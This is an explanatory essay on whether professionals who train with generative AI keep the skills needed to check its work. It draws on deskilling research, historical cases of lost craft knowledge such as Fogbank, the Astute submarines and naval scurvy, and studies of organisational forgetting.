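# Whether professions trained with AI can still check its work: lost craft knowledge, current evidence and possible tests

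## The claim and the steps it depends on

Medicine, law, accounting, engineering and many other professions train newcomers by giving them simple work and having experienced people correct it. Over some years, the newcomers learn to do the work and judge it, and eventually they correct others. Generative AI, software that writes text or code on request, can now do much of that simple work, so researchers in several fields ask whether people who train with AI will learn enough to tell when it is wrong.

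Suppose a software company asks an engineer in her second year to approve a change to its payment system. An AI system wrote the change, which makes the program retry a card payment if the bank's reply does not arrive. The code is tidy and passes every automatic test, but if the first payment went through and only the reply was lost, the customer pays twice. An older colleague who once wrote such code, and then spent a weekend refunding customers, would look for that fault first. The younger engineer, who has approved many payment changes but never written one, finds the code clear and approves it.

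That engineer is invented, but there are similar cases and concerns in several professions. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a doctor in specialist training whose AI-written note was "flawless" but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* reports interviews about computer-read heart traces, in which one participant spoke of worries about juniors "born into that system". In Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information systems researcher at the Hanken School of Economics, expects that future programmers without hands-on experience may not understand the foundations of coding well. He thinks the same of accounting and law.

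### Five links

The claim behind these worries is a chain:

1. AI takes over the tasks on which novices used to train.
2. Novices therefore learn less than earlier novices did.
3. What they fail to learn is what a person needs in order to check the work.
4. Humans still have to check it.
5. The older experts retire before anyone notices the gap or fills it.

If any of these five steps is false, the claim fails. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give the claim about a 33% chance. The steps are probably not independent, because a profession whose novices learn much less is also more likely to have lost the knowledge that checking needs, so the chance should be somewhat higher. Some of the damage can occur even if the claim is false. If only step 5 is false, the profession still has a poorly trained cohort (people who entered in the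 same period and trained with the same tools), but it has time to retrain them.

Hiring figures, surveys and logs of AI use provide evidence about link 1. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, observe that AI lets novices produce expert-level output. An employer who can get such output from a novice has less reason to start her on easy work. But a hospital or law firm can keep some tasks for trainees because it wants trained people later, so AI's abilities alone do not determine what work novices do.

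The most direct evidence for link 2 comes from experiments in which people learn something with or without AI and then all take a test of unaided performance, meaning how well they do a task without AI. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports one such trial with software developers, run by a company that sells an AI assistant. Cognitive offloading is the reason to expect a drop in unaided performance. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe it as using outside supports, such as calculators or satellite navigation, to reduce mental labour. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Scientific American that people can perform at a high level by "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing those skills themselves. However, experiments usually cover a short session, while professional training takes years.

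Link 3 is a separate claim from link 2, although it looks like a restatement. Checking ability is the ability to tell correct work from faulty work, including work produced by AI. A person can have it without being able to produce the work, as many editors do. *AI In Dental Education* describes a related idea, "AI critical appraisal", which means evaluating a particular AI output against clinical evidence, professional guidelines and the clinician's own independent reasoning. Independent reasoning depends on fundamentals, the concepts and basic procedures of a profession that a person can apply without AI. A dentist who lacks these fundamentals can still compare an AI's treatment plan with a guideline, but not with her own reasoning.

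The habit of checking AI output also does not guarantee the ability to check it well. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a survey in which 91.6% of students endorsed verifying AI output, but the students reported less growth in judging its accuracy. One student who consulted authoritative sources said that "my judgment is not yet that strong".

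The direct test of link 3 uses seeded errors, known mistakes that a researcher places in a set of outputs to see who catches them. A checker who misses one may not have known enough to see it, or may have known enough but deferred to the machine anyway. The second case is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own judgment or the evidence contradicts it, and it can also affect experts who trained without AI. A researcher testing link 3 therefore has to compare people with different training on the same errors, and preferably ask them afterwards to solve the same problems unaided.

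Link 4 depends on how often AI systems make errors, how well humans check AI work compared with other AI systems, and rules about who is responsible for a decision. Progress in AI is more likely to change this link than any other, and findings about last year's models may not apply to this year's. The law could also keep requiring a human signature after the human no longer adds anything, in which case the need for human checking would be mostly a formality.

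Link 5 concerns timing. Relevant sources include the ages of practising experts, exam results over many years, past cases of lost craft knowledge and formal models of how expertise passes between generations. A firm that stops training juniors can still hire experts trained by other firms, so it may see no effect for years. Jacob Sherson, who directs the Center for Hybrid Intelligence at Aarhus University, says in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* (2025) that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight". *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) similarly predicts that when learners let AI displace their practice, the harm does not show in work done with AI and appears years later. Both forecasts are reasonable, but generative AI is too new for anyone to have followed a cohort trained with it until its teachers retired.

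### Losing a skill and never having had it

*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a *New England Journal of Medicine* review article for doctors who supervise trainees, defines three ways a person can end up without a skill. Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is when a novice fails to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. Mis-skilling is learning wrong habits or judgments from faulty AI output. Abdulnour and colleagues link these risks to offloading complex tasks such as clinical reasoning. They think handing over rote tasks can help, since it frees working memory for harder ones.

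The article took the terms from earlier work, which it cites, and later writers disagree about who coined them. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* credits a *Nature Medicine* article of May 2026, which appeared nine months too late to have coined them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the three terms together. It adds that mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career, and that a clinician with long general experience may still be close to a novice when facing an unfamiliar presentation. *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* (Natali and colleagues, 2025) uses "upskilling inhibition" to mean much the same thing as never-skilling.

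Deskilling can be detected because the person used to do better. In The New Atlantis' *Stack Underflow*, a programmer with more than ten years' experience describes a coding test in which he could explain the solution but could no longer write a tree, a basic data structure, in Java. He was shocked because he remembered being able to do it. A novice who never learned to write one would have no such memory, and her employer would have no earlier score to compare with her current one. Tsim and colleagues write that, in medical training, assessments that assume prior competence do not register a missing skill as deterioration if the trainee never had it. They also say there is no direct evidence of this "never-skilling" in clinical trainees.

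To detect it, a researcher has to compare her with other people. Earlier cohorts could serve, but they differ in schooling, selection and workload as well as in their tools. Contemporaries who train without AI would be better, but they become scarce as AI spreads. A profession that has set the same unaided examination for decades is much better placed to make this comparison than one that judges its juniors by finished work, because AI can make anyone's finished work look good.

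### Why judgment might need practice

The usual argument that judgment has to come from experience goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. Shapin's *An Example of the Good Life* gives his dictum as "We know more than we can tell". People who can ride a bicycle cannot write instructions that would let a non-cyclist ride after reading them. Such tacit knowledge is practical knowledge that its holder cannot fully write down and that others acquire by working alongside her. Polanyi explained it by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A person can attend to a thing, or she can rely on her awareness of it while attending to the whole it belongs to. A doctor looking at a patient's face attends to the illness and relies on signs she could not list. If she attended to the signs one by one, her grasp of the whole would suffer.

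Polanyi's own example from a profession, retold in Front Porch Republic, is a psychiatrist who showed his students a patient having a mild fit. The students disagreed about whether it was an epileptic or a hystero-epileptic seizure. He told them that it was a true epileptic seizure, that he could not tell them how to recognise one, and that they would learn to with more experience.

The story only partly supports link 3. It suggests that no checklist would have given the students their teacher's ability to recognize seizures, and by the same reasoning no written guide to payment code would quite replace the older engineer. But the students were going to learn by seeing seizures alongside someone who could name them, without having to produce anything themselves. If people can learn to judge AI-written work the same way, from many examples and a knowledgeable person's verdict on each, then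 they can stop producing such work without necessarily losing the ability to check it.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the stronger argument for practice itself. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about the operators of automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

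Automating the easy parts of an operator's job can make the difficult parts harder, because watching a plant does not maintain the skill needed to take it over. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new level of output with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, and the output swings above and below the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching may now handle the plant like a beginner. He also has to take over when something unusual is wrong and he needs more skill than average. In Bainbridge's account, knowledge of the process also develops only through use and feedback, and people mostly don't retain what they learn in a classroom without practical exercises.

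She then applied this to later generations and came close to stating the whole claim. She wrote that there was "some concern" that automated systems monitored by former manual operators were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. She gave no data for this. The operators she described also had only seconds or minutes to act, and she ended by remarking that people who work without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. An engineer reviewing payment code has hours and can look up how such code fails, if it occurs to her that it might.

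In the same paper, Bainbridge also pointed out that a plant has an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator has to check that it works. He cannot follow its calculations as they happen, so he can only decide whether the results look acceptable. She called this an impossible task. If she is right, even a long apprenticeship would not enable people to check a system that clearly outperforms them, and losing apprenticeships would matter correspondingly less. She nonetheless expected people to stay involved, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. As a remedy, she proposed a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would so rarely have to step in.

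### The case against the claim

Professions have dropped lower-level skills many times and have usually performed better afterwards. *The Age of De-Skilling* (Appiah, 2025), an essay in *The Atlantic*, gives several examples. Sailors replaced detailed star reading with the sextant and later the sextant with satellites, and engineers moved from slide rules to calculators to computers. Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, says individual virtuosity declined each time while overall performance improved. When spreadsheets arrived, accountants stopped adding up columns and spent more time on tax strategy and risk. Autor (2024) describes the same turnover in economic terms. Farriery and typesetting skills once earned a premium, while oncology and software engineering did not exist until innovations created a need for them.

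Even never-skilling, where people never learn a skill, can be harmless. Tsim and colleagues repeat an example from Ke and colleagues, who note that surgeons trained since keyhole surgery became widespread never learned to operate without it and do not need to. The example is imperfect, since surgeons sometimes have to switch to an open operation partway through. Appiah would compare people who use AI with people who don't, because most work is collaborative and this comparison is what matters to a patient or client. If people do better with AI, it may be acceptable for their own skills to be somewhat weaker.

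Judgment may also have other sources. Appiah suggests that mastery can shift "from production to appraisal", and cites a 2024 study in which programmers using the AI assistant GitHub Copilot spent less time writing code and more time assessing it. A junior who reviews a thousand pieces of AI-written code, with good feedback on each, could plausibly become a better checker than one who wrote fifty by hand. Juniors also show some sign of taking checking seriously of their own accord. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) found through interviews that junior developers chose between AI and manual work according to whether they could check the result, a rule each had worked out alone rather than learned from senior colleagues. They were more cautious than earlier research had predicted, because mistakes had worse consequences for them. This is decent evidence about motivation but much weaker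 evidence about ability, since the engineer with the payment code might be as careful as anyone and still never have heard of a double charge.

Appiah grants that "collaboration presupposes competence", and that nobody can lose a skill she never had. In his historical cases, people could usually find out easily that the tool was wrong, which is often not possible in AI-assisted professional work. A navigator eventually sees the coast, and a bookkeeper sees that a column of figures doesn't balance. Where software tests or laboratory results expose errors in AI output as easily, link 3 is weak and the optimists are probably right. Errors in a legal opinion or a treatment plan may not come to light for years, if ever, so catching them depends more on the checker's own understanding.

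Appiah proposes keeping a reserve of people with skills that are seldom needed. The US Naval Academy brought back basic celestial navigation out of concern that an enemy might jam satellite signals, and a few competent sailors may be enough to guide a fleet. That works because satellite failure is rare and obvious. Faults in AI-written code can appear on any day and go unnoticed, in which case a few experts held in reserve cannot help.

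## Case histories of lost craft knowledge

People who worry that AI will erode expertise usually point to older cases in which an organisation tried to repeat something it had once done well and couldn't. Examples come from American nuclear weapons, British submarines and naval medicine. The usual example of how to prevent such a loss is a shrine in Japan.

### Weapons designers and their judgment

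MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, asked whether a technology can disappear along with the people who practise it. They drew on the history of how nuclear weapons spread and on designers' recollections, and concluded that the designers' tacit knowledge was crucial. They argued that, with some qualifications, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one. A later team would still have the physics, the surviving documents and the knowledge that a bomb is possible, but its work would be closer to reinventing the bomb than to copying it.

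In their account of the research in The Independent, Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that even great physicists had badly underestimated.

The history of how the weapons spread is weaker evidence than it looks. Britain had scientists at Los Alamos during the war but did not test a bomb until 1952. However, it also had to build reactors to make plutonium, which takes years however much the designers know. The designers' recollections are more direct evidence, though designers have some motive to believe that nobody could do their job from documents.

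MacKenzie and Spinardi added that a ban on testing could destroy knowledge even if no country disarmed. The United States stopped full-scale nuclear tests in 1992 and kept its designers, who came to rely on computer simulation. The MIT Press Reader's *Virtual Nuclear Weapons Design and the Blur of Reality* reports that senior scientists at the weapons laboratories called young designers immersed in simulation "drunk drivers", meaning that their judgment had got worse while they thought they were doing fine. Adam Luft, a senior designer at Los Alamos, was more sympathetic, because the new rules forced the young designers to work without full-scale tests to check their designs against.

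This could be the ordinary complaint of older professionals about younger ones, and the account gives no sign that anyone tested both groups on the same problems. It is still the part of the nuclear story most like work with AI, because the designers kept designing but lost the tests that used to show them when they were wrong. Ron Cosimi, a retired physicist who once directed such tests, told the magazine of Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) that some information disappeared when testing stopped. He said knowledge in his day "went from one brain to another, and now a lot of it is gone".

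### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead for the missiles on American submarines. The United States made the material during the 1980s and later closed the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed Fogbank again.

In *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced what went wrong. NNSA had kept few records of the manufacturing process. Almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left, and the only old facility left was a small pilot plant.

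NNSA knew all this at the start and ranked Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years to relearn the process, to practise on the pilot plant in the meantime, and to develop a substitute in case both efforts failed. The new plant opened about a year late. Work at the pilot plant stopped after 2003, when NNSA moved the money elsewhere. It resumed in 2004, but staff did less than planned. NNSA also dropped the substitute early on. The Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests, computer models could not yet show that the alternative would behave the same way, and NNSA was confident it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. Its own review of an earlier refurbishment had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

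In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and NNSA completed the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million for the belated work on a substitute, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant and its technicians ready during the delay.

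Lost knowledge explains only part of the delay and extra cost. GAO observed that the new plant opened late by almost exactly as long as the whole programme was delayed, and thought better management might have avoided the extra cost. On that reading, NNSA could have relearned the process on schedule by giving its staff the two years it thought they needed.

Los Alamos published its own account in 2009, which The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes. Most of the original personnel had gone, so the new team rebuilt the process from historical records. Modern purification methods removed more of an impurity that the finished product needed, which made the new material purer than the old but worse. The original makers had never documented, tested or controlled the impurity because they did not know that it mattered. After investigators traced the fault, the team began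 adding the impurity on purpose and monitoring the amount.

The impurity doesn't fit well with the way the Fogbank story is often told, as a case of tacit knowledge lost when its holders retired. The new team eventually learned about the impurity, but Fogbank's inventors had not known about it, so NNSA couldn't have found out by bringing every retired worker back to the plant. Those workers might have insisted on the old purification method out of habit, and it would have worked, but for a reason nobody understood.

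NNSA denied that it had ever forgotten how to make FOGBANK, in questions and answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It blamed its troubles on having to build a new production capacity from scratch, though it conceded that retirements had complicated the task. NNSA had reason to play the problem down, because GAO had criticized it. But GAO's phrase "lost knowledge" covers three different things: missing records, missing people, and a fact that nobody had ever known.

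Although NNSA had lost the ability to make Fogbank, it could still tell good material from bad. The faulty batches of 2007 therefore delayed the refurbished warheads instead of ending up inside them.

### The Astute submarines

Britain's shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness laid the keel of its last Vanguard-class submarine in 1993 and the keel of HMS *Astute*, the first boat of the next class, in 2001. During the 1990s the yard shed much of its workforce. The Ministry of Defence had also transferred responsibilities for design and management to industry.

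The consequences became clear during construction, as the builders fell behind and costs rose. In 2003 the ministry agreed to put in about £430 million more, and engineers from Electric Boat, an American submarine yard, came to help. By late 2009 the first three boats were nearly five years late and more than £1 billion over budget.

In *Learning from Experience*, a 2011 RAND study for the Ministry of Defence, Schank, Lacroix and colleagues found that the ministry and the builders had greatly underestimated the effects of the long gap between submarine programmes. They had also underestimated the effects of moving responsibilities to the private sector. Because the two causes coincided, their effects can't be separated by studying a single programme. The yard was also learning new design software, so the overrun is a poor measure of the gap's effect.

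The transfer of responsibilities may be more relevant to checking than the lost shipbuilding skills. A ministry that designs submarines employs people who can spot errors in a builder's drawings. If it leaves the design to the builder, those people have less to do, and eventually the ministry has fewer of them. As the customer, it still has to decide whether to accept the boat. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (2012) lists testing and management, along with design and construction, among the skills that decline without deliberate effort. It recommends documenting past lessons, good and bad, with enough context for readers to judge whether each lesson still applies, and using them in later programmes.

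### Lemons, limes and scurvy

Scurvy is caused by a lack of vitamin C and is fatal if untreated. In 1747 James Lind, a Royal Navy surgeon, split twelve sailors with scurvy into pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The Navy did not begin to issue lemon juice widely until 1795, after which scurvy almost disappeared from its ships.

In the 1860s the Navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to limes from the West Indies, where British planters grew them. Limes contain much less vitamin C than lemons, and the way suppliers prepared and stored the juice destroyed much of that. The change seemed harmless at the time because people used the words "lemon" and "lime" loosely, and many doctors thought that the acid in the juice prevented scurvy, in which case limes looked at least as good.

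Hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had shortened voyages. Scurvy usually takes months without fresh food to develop, and most crews now reached port well before that. The Navy kept issuing juice and its sailors stayed healthy, so the juice appeared to work.

Polar expeditions still kept men away from fresh food for long periods. A British expedition to the Arctic in 1875–76 had a serious outbreak of scurvy. The official inquiry blamed its commander for sending out sledge parties without lime juice, and so defended the weak remedy. Twenty years later, on another Arctic expedition, sailors who took their lime juice and ate preserved food got scurvy, while men who ate fresh bear meat stayed well. Some doctors concluded that the juice had never mattered and that poisons in badly tinned meat caused the disease. Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition, which set out in 1901, followed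 that theory and had scurvy too. Fresh seal meat cured the men, which was consistent with both the tinned meat theory and the actual cause, a lack of vitamin C.

Laboratory work resolved the confusion. In 1907 two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, produced scurvy in guinea pigs, which, unlike most animals, cannot make their own vitamin C. Scientists could then test foods without waiting for sailors to fall ill. In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues at the Lister Institute in London used this method to compare lemons and limes. Fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as potent against scurvy as fresh lemon juice, and preserved lime juice had almost no effect. At about the same time, Alice Henderson Smith showed from historical records that the juice behind the Navy's early success had come mostly from lemons.

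Of these cases, scurvy is the closest to a loss of the ability to evaluate. The Navy kept using a remedy, with official backing, after it could no longer tell whether the remedy worked, though it had not forgotten how to make anything. Under sail, every long voyage showed whether the juice prevented scurvy. Steamships shortened voyages and so ended this test without anyone deciding to end it. When polar expeditions again kept crews away long enough to test the juice, doctors no longer knew enough to interpret the result. Officials or experts gave two successive explanations, which contradicted each other and were both wrong.

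The scurvy case is only partly comparable to a profession losing a skill, because the Navy lost feedback more than it lost skill. Naval surgeons in 1800 had no ability to judge citrus juice that their grandsons failed to learn. Lind's generation did not know about vitamins either, but it had a crude test that happened to be adequate. For the claim about AI, the case is good evidence that an institution can go on for decades with a failing safeguard, but rather weak evidence about what individuals learn from practice.

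### Rebuilding Ise Shrine

The Grand Shrine of Ise, in central Japan, has two main sanctuaries made of cypress wood and thatch. Every twenty years carpenters build new ones on adjoining plots and then take the old ones down. The custom goes back to 690. The most recent rebuilding finished in 2013, and preparations for the next, due in 2033, have begun. Craftspeople also remake more than 1,500 sacred objects, including textiles, swords and lacquerware.

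The purpose is religious, but the interval also suits training. A carpenter who joins one rebuilding in his twenties can lead the next in his forties and advise on a third in his sixties, so each generation does the whole job alongside people who have done it before. The 2013 rebuilding cost more than 50 billion yen, roughly half a billion dollars, although there was no practical need to replace the buildings.

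The rebuilding system at Ise once broke down, though accounts that hold it up as a model tend to leave this out. Money ran out during the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, and the Inner Shrine had no full rebuilding between 1462 and 1585. When work resumed, nobody alive had seen it done. The builders had written records, some going back to 804, and Japanese carpenters had never stopped building shrines and temples elsewhere, so most of the necessary skills were still in daily use. Historians think some details of the buildings changed over the centuries, and after such a long gap the carpenters of 1585 could not have compared their work with the original.

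### Comparing the cases

| Case | Length of the interruption | What people had written down | Had demand ended? | How failure became visible | Was the knowledge recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | Nearly two decades | Few records, and nothing about the role of the impurity | Yes, until the refurbishment programme | Faulty batches at the plant | Yes, and the new team understood the process better |
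| Astute | Eight years between keels | Designs of earlier classes | No, orders had paused | Delays and overspending during construction | Yes, with American help |
| Scurvy | None in the issue of juice, but about fifty years on the weaker kind | Lind's trial and naval records, with loose names for the fruit | No, but short voyages hid the need | Sick men on polar expeditions | Yes, through animal experiments |
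| Ise Shrine | Normally twenty years, once more than 120 | Records of buildings and rituals | No, the money had run out | Shrine buildings visibly ageing | Largely, with some changes |

The length of an interruption is a poor guide to the damage it does. An eight-year gap between laying submarine keels did great harm at Barrow, whereas shrine building at Ise survived a gap fifteen times as long. The most likely reason is that Japan had many carpenters, while Britain had only one yard building nuclear submarines and had to borrow experts from abroad. A wooden shrine is also much simpler than a submarine. Whether people nearby still do similar work may therefore matter more than the length of the gap.

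Written records existed in every case and helped, but they were not enough. The Fogbank team needed them to have a process to repair, and Smith needed them to show which fruit the Navy had used. But people write down what they think is important, and neither the impurity nor the difference between two sour fruits had seemed important.

The cases differ most in how and when the failure was discovered. At the Fogbank plant, a test caught it before a bad product reached anyone. At Barrow, it became apparent from the schedule and the accounts. The failure of lime juice was discovered only when men fell ill, and even then experts misread it for decades. How much harm the loss did depended on whether an independent test of the result had survived.

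### From lost crafts to professions that use AI

These cases are a selected sample, because an organisation that restarts an old process without trouble does not attract government auditors. GAO wrote that NNSA had faced numerous technical challenges in the two refurbishments it examined, and that it had chosen to report on two of the most significant. Fogbank was one of those two. The submarine literature is slightly less selective, since a companion volume, RAND's *Learning from Experience*, draws lessons from five American, British and Australian programmes, but it also covers only large programmes that somebody thought worth studying.

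Crafts that die out after everyone has stopped needing them harm no one and attract few historians, so the record makes loss look more harmful than it usually is. Some harmful losses must also be missing from the record, because a safeguard can fail without anyone finding out. Without polar exploration, the weakness of lime juice would have stayed hidden for longer. Nobody knows which omission is larger. The cases prove that such losses happen but provide almost no evidence of how often. To estimate that, a researcher would need a list of all the processes that some organisation had paused and restarted, including those that restarted without trouble. Production records from shipyards and aircraft factories come closer to this because they count every unit. Joseph Henrich modelled the conditions for loss, but he too started from one striking case, prehistoric Tasmania's loss of its more complex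 tools.

A second objection is that Fogbank production and submarine building stopped, whereas lawyers, doctors and programmers who use AI carry on working. This could help them, because continuing work produces feedback that a reviewer can learn from, such as a court rejecting an argument or a patient coming back with the same complaint. It could also hurt them, because a loss of skill is harder to notice when work never stops. NNSA could list Fogbank as a risk in 2000 because everybody knew that the plant had closed. When AI takes over the drafting and a junior approves the drafts, no comparable event would prompt anyone to list the lost skill as a risk.

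That is why scurvy, and the designers who lost their nuclear tests, are better comparisons than Fogbank. In both cases, the work continued after the test disappeared. The young engineer who approved the payment code in the earlier example could be in a similar position. Because a bank's reply seldom goes missing, her approvals may look sound for a year or more. If the bank then has an outage and thousands of customers pay twice, her managers could reasonably blame the AI system, the bank or the test suite. They might not think to ask whether their reviewers had ever learned how such code fails, just as the inquiry into the Arctic expedition did not ask whether the juice worked.

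Even so, the professions have some large advantages over the Royal Navy. For decades the Navy could test its juice only on sailors, but a software company or a hospital can test its reviewers with seeded errors now and compare the results with those of older colleagues who are still working. The professions are also much larger than the group that once made Fogbank. A skill that hundreds of thousands of people have will not vanish because one employer neglects it, although it could fade everywhere at once if all employers adopt the same tools in the same few years.

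AI may also preserve knowledge better than the old archives did. Los Alamos has built a tool called Terrier that lets staff with the right clearance search more than two million documents on its classified network by asking questions in ordinary language. The project's manager estimated that cataloguing eight decades of such papers by hand would take about 2,000 years. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory magazine, the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made the plutonium cores of American warheads, documented every step in detail, and the laboratory now uses those documents to make cores again. If the makers of Fogbank had left records like these, and their successors had been able to search them with a tool like Terrier, they might have found the impurity sooner. AI systems that do professional work can also log each draft and correction, which few human experts have done.

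A search tool would not have found a note about the impurity, because nobody had written one. To help, it would have had to lead someone to notice that the old and new purification methods differed and to suspect that the difference mattered. Today's AI systems might well do that, but somebody would still have to run the experiment and judge the answer.

The laboratory doesn't treat the archive as a replacement for training. One of its physicists says that new staff in weapons design take five to ten years to become truly productive. Some take a three-year course that fills up to twenty hours a week. The laboratory has also recorded more than 100 videos of experienced employees, many close to retirement, explaining how they work and why they made their decisions.

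## Skill loss measured before generative AI

Economists have used the labour records of shipyards and aircraft factories to estimate how fast producers lose what they have learned. Researchers have also studied pilots, accountants and schoolchildren who let a machine do part of their work.

### Forgetting in shipyards and aircraft factories

The method begins with learning. In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that each aircraft took less labour as a manufacturer built more of them, and engineers came to expect a fall of about 20% every time total production doubled. Economists write this as

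L = A × E^θ

where L is the labour hours for one plane, E is the firm's experience, A sets the starting level, and θ is a negative number that determines how steeply the hours fall. In the traditional version, E is just the number of planes built so far, so a plane from ten years ago counts as much as one from last month.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, dropped that assumption and let experience shrink:

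E this month = δ × E last month + units built last month

Here δ is the retention rate, the share of experience that remains after a month. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they use the recorded hours and production dates to find the values of A, θ and δ that together best predict the hours.

Forgetting can be measured this way only if production has been uneven. A factory that builds at a steady pace also gains and loses experience steadily, so its hours follow a smooth curve that several combinations of learning and forgetting would fit. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) gives the example of data that fit both a 20% learning rate with no forgetting and a 25% learning rate with 5% forgetting. A slump followed by a recovery separates the two, because hours per plane go up when orders return if there has been forgetting and stay low otherwise.

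Argote and her co-authors used records of the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built to a standard design during the Second World War. They estimated that a yard retained about 75% of its experience from one month to the next. At that rate, a yard that stopped building for a year would keep about 3% of its experience (0.75 to the twelfth power).

Benkard had better data for the purpose. Lockheed gave him its direct labour hours for the L-1011 TriStar, and he could use the figures for 238 of the 250 airliners built between 1970 and 1984. Demand was erratic, and yearly output ranged from 4 to 42 planes. The hours per plane followed a classic learning curve down to 226,000 for the 112th, about a sixth of the hours for the first. They then rose, with a later peak at plane 181, finished in March 1980.

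His preferred estimate of monthly retention was 0.96, which leaves 61% after twelve months. With his estimate of −0.63 for θ, a firm that built nothing for a year would need about 36% more labour for its next plane than for its last. Adding the retention rate to the traditional model explained more than three quarters of the variation that the model had left unexplained.

Benkard tested other explanations for the rise in labour hours per plane. A strike in late 1977 is an unlikely cause, because Lockheed was building few planes at the time and hours peaked more than two years later. Lockheed might also have kept idle workers on the payroll, but then hours per plane should have peaked when output was lowest, and they peaked when output was high again. The L-1011-500, a new version with a shorter fuselage, did explain part of the rise. The first one took roughly 25% more labour than an older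 version would have, and only about 70% of experience carried over between the new and older versions, although the same plants built both.

Some of these estimates have held up better than others. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used primary records from the National Archives and found much lower rates of forgetting than earlier studies had, rates that "may well be zero". He could account for changes in what the yards were building. When a yard switches to a more difficult ship, its labor hours rise, and a model that treats all ships alike will count that rise as forgetting.

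The L-1011 result has met a similar objection. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a re-analysis by Morris Kleiner of the University of Minnesota and two economists who had worked on the costs of another airliner, the MD-80, at McDonnell Douglas. Once they accounted for parts shortages, strikes and the removal of parts from unfinished planes to repair grounded ones, forgetting had a much smaller role in the L-1011 and no clear role in the MD-80. However, they had no figures for Lockheed's parts shortages and used a proxy. They also pointed out that costs rose only slightly around strikes and soon fell back. This is weak evidence about the effects of retirement, because supervisors keep working through a strike and most strikers return.

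Some forgetting at Lockheed seems likely, but nobody has established the rate. The 3% figure for the shipyards is probably wrong.

### People who forget and people who leave

Even a correct retention rate would not show whether workers had forgotten anything, because a firm also loses experience when skilled people leave and beginners replace them. Lockheed's union agreement made this worse. It let senior workers take the posts of junior ones during layoffs and gave existing staff first claim on vacancies, so a single opening could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar jobs.

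David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, studied ambulance crews to separate the loss caused by staff turnover from the fading of individual skills. They had records of every trauma-related ambulance run in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005 and could link performance to individual paramedics. Their model uses separate retention rates for the experience of people who stay and people who have left, and it lets a newcomer's recent work count for less than a veteran's. Factory studies without data on individuals have to assume these differences don't exist. Turnover contributed twice as much to the ambulance companies' losses as the fading of individual skills did.

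Paramedics change jobs often, so the ratio may not apply to accountants or surgeons. It still supports one reason to worry about retirements, that an organisation can lose a lot of skill even if no one in it gets worse at their job. Refresher courses help people who have stopped practising, but an employer that keeps losing its veterans needs to persuade them to stay or train their successors before they leave.

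Labour hours are also an imperfect measure of skill. A yard can build faster by lowering quality, and Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found evidence that some of the wartime productivity gains came about this way. David and Brachet cite research in which speed decayed more readily than accuracy, so a slower workforce may still know what good work looks like.

In all these models, a firm gains experience only by producing. A law firm whose juniors approve AI-written contracts is still producing contracts, but its juniors may learn much less from each one than if they had drafted it. The L-1011 figures give some reason for concern, since only about 70% of what workers had learned carried over even between two versions of the same plane. No production study measured how much of what people learn by approving work carries over to doing it.

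### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots have flown with capable automation for decades, and researchers can safely take it away in a simulator. Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and three colleagues did this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They gave 16 airline pilots routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation the pilots could use. They graded the flying and periodically asked the pilots what they were thinking about.

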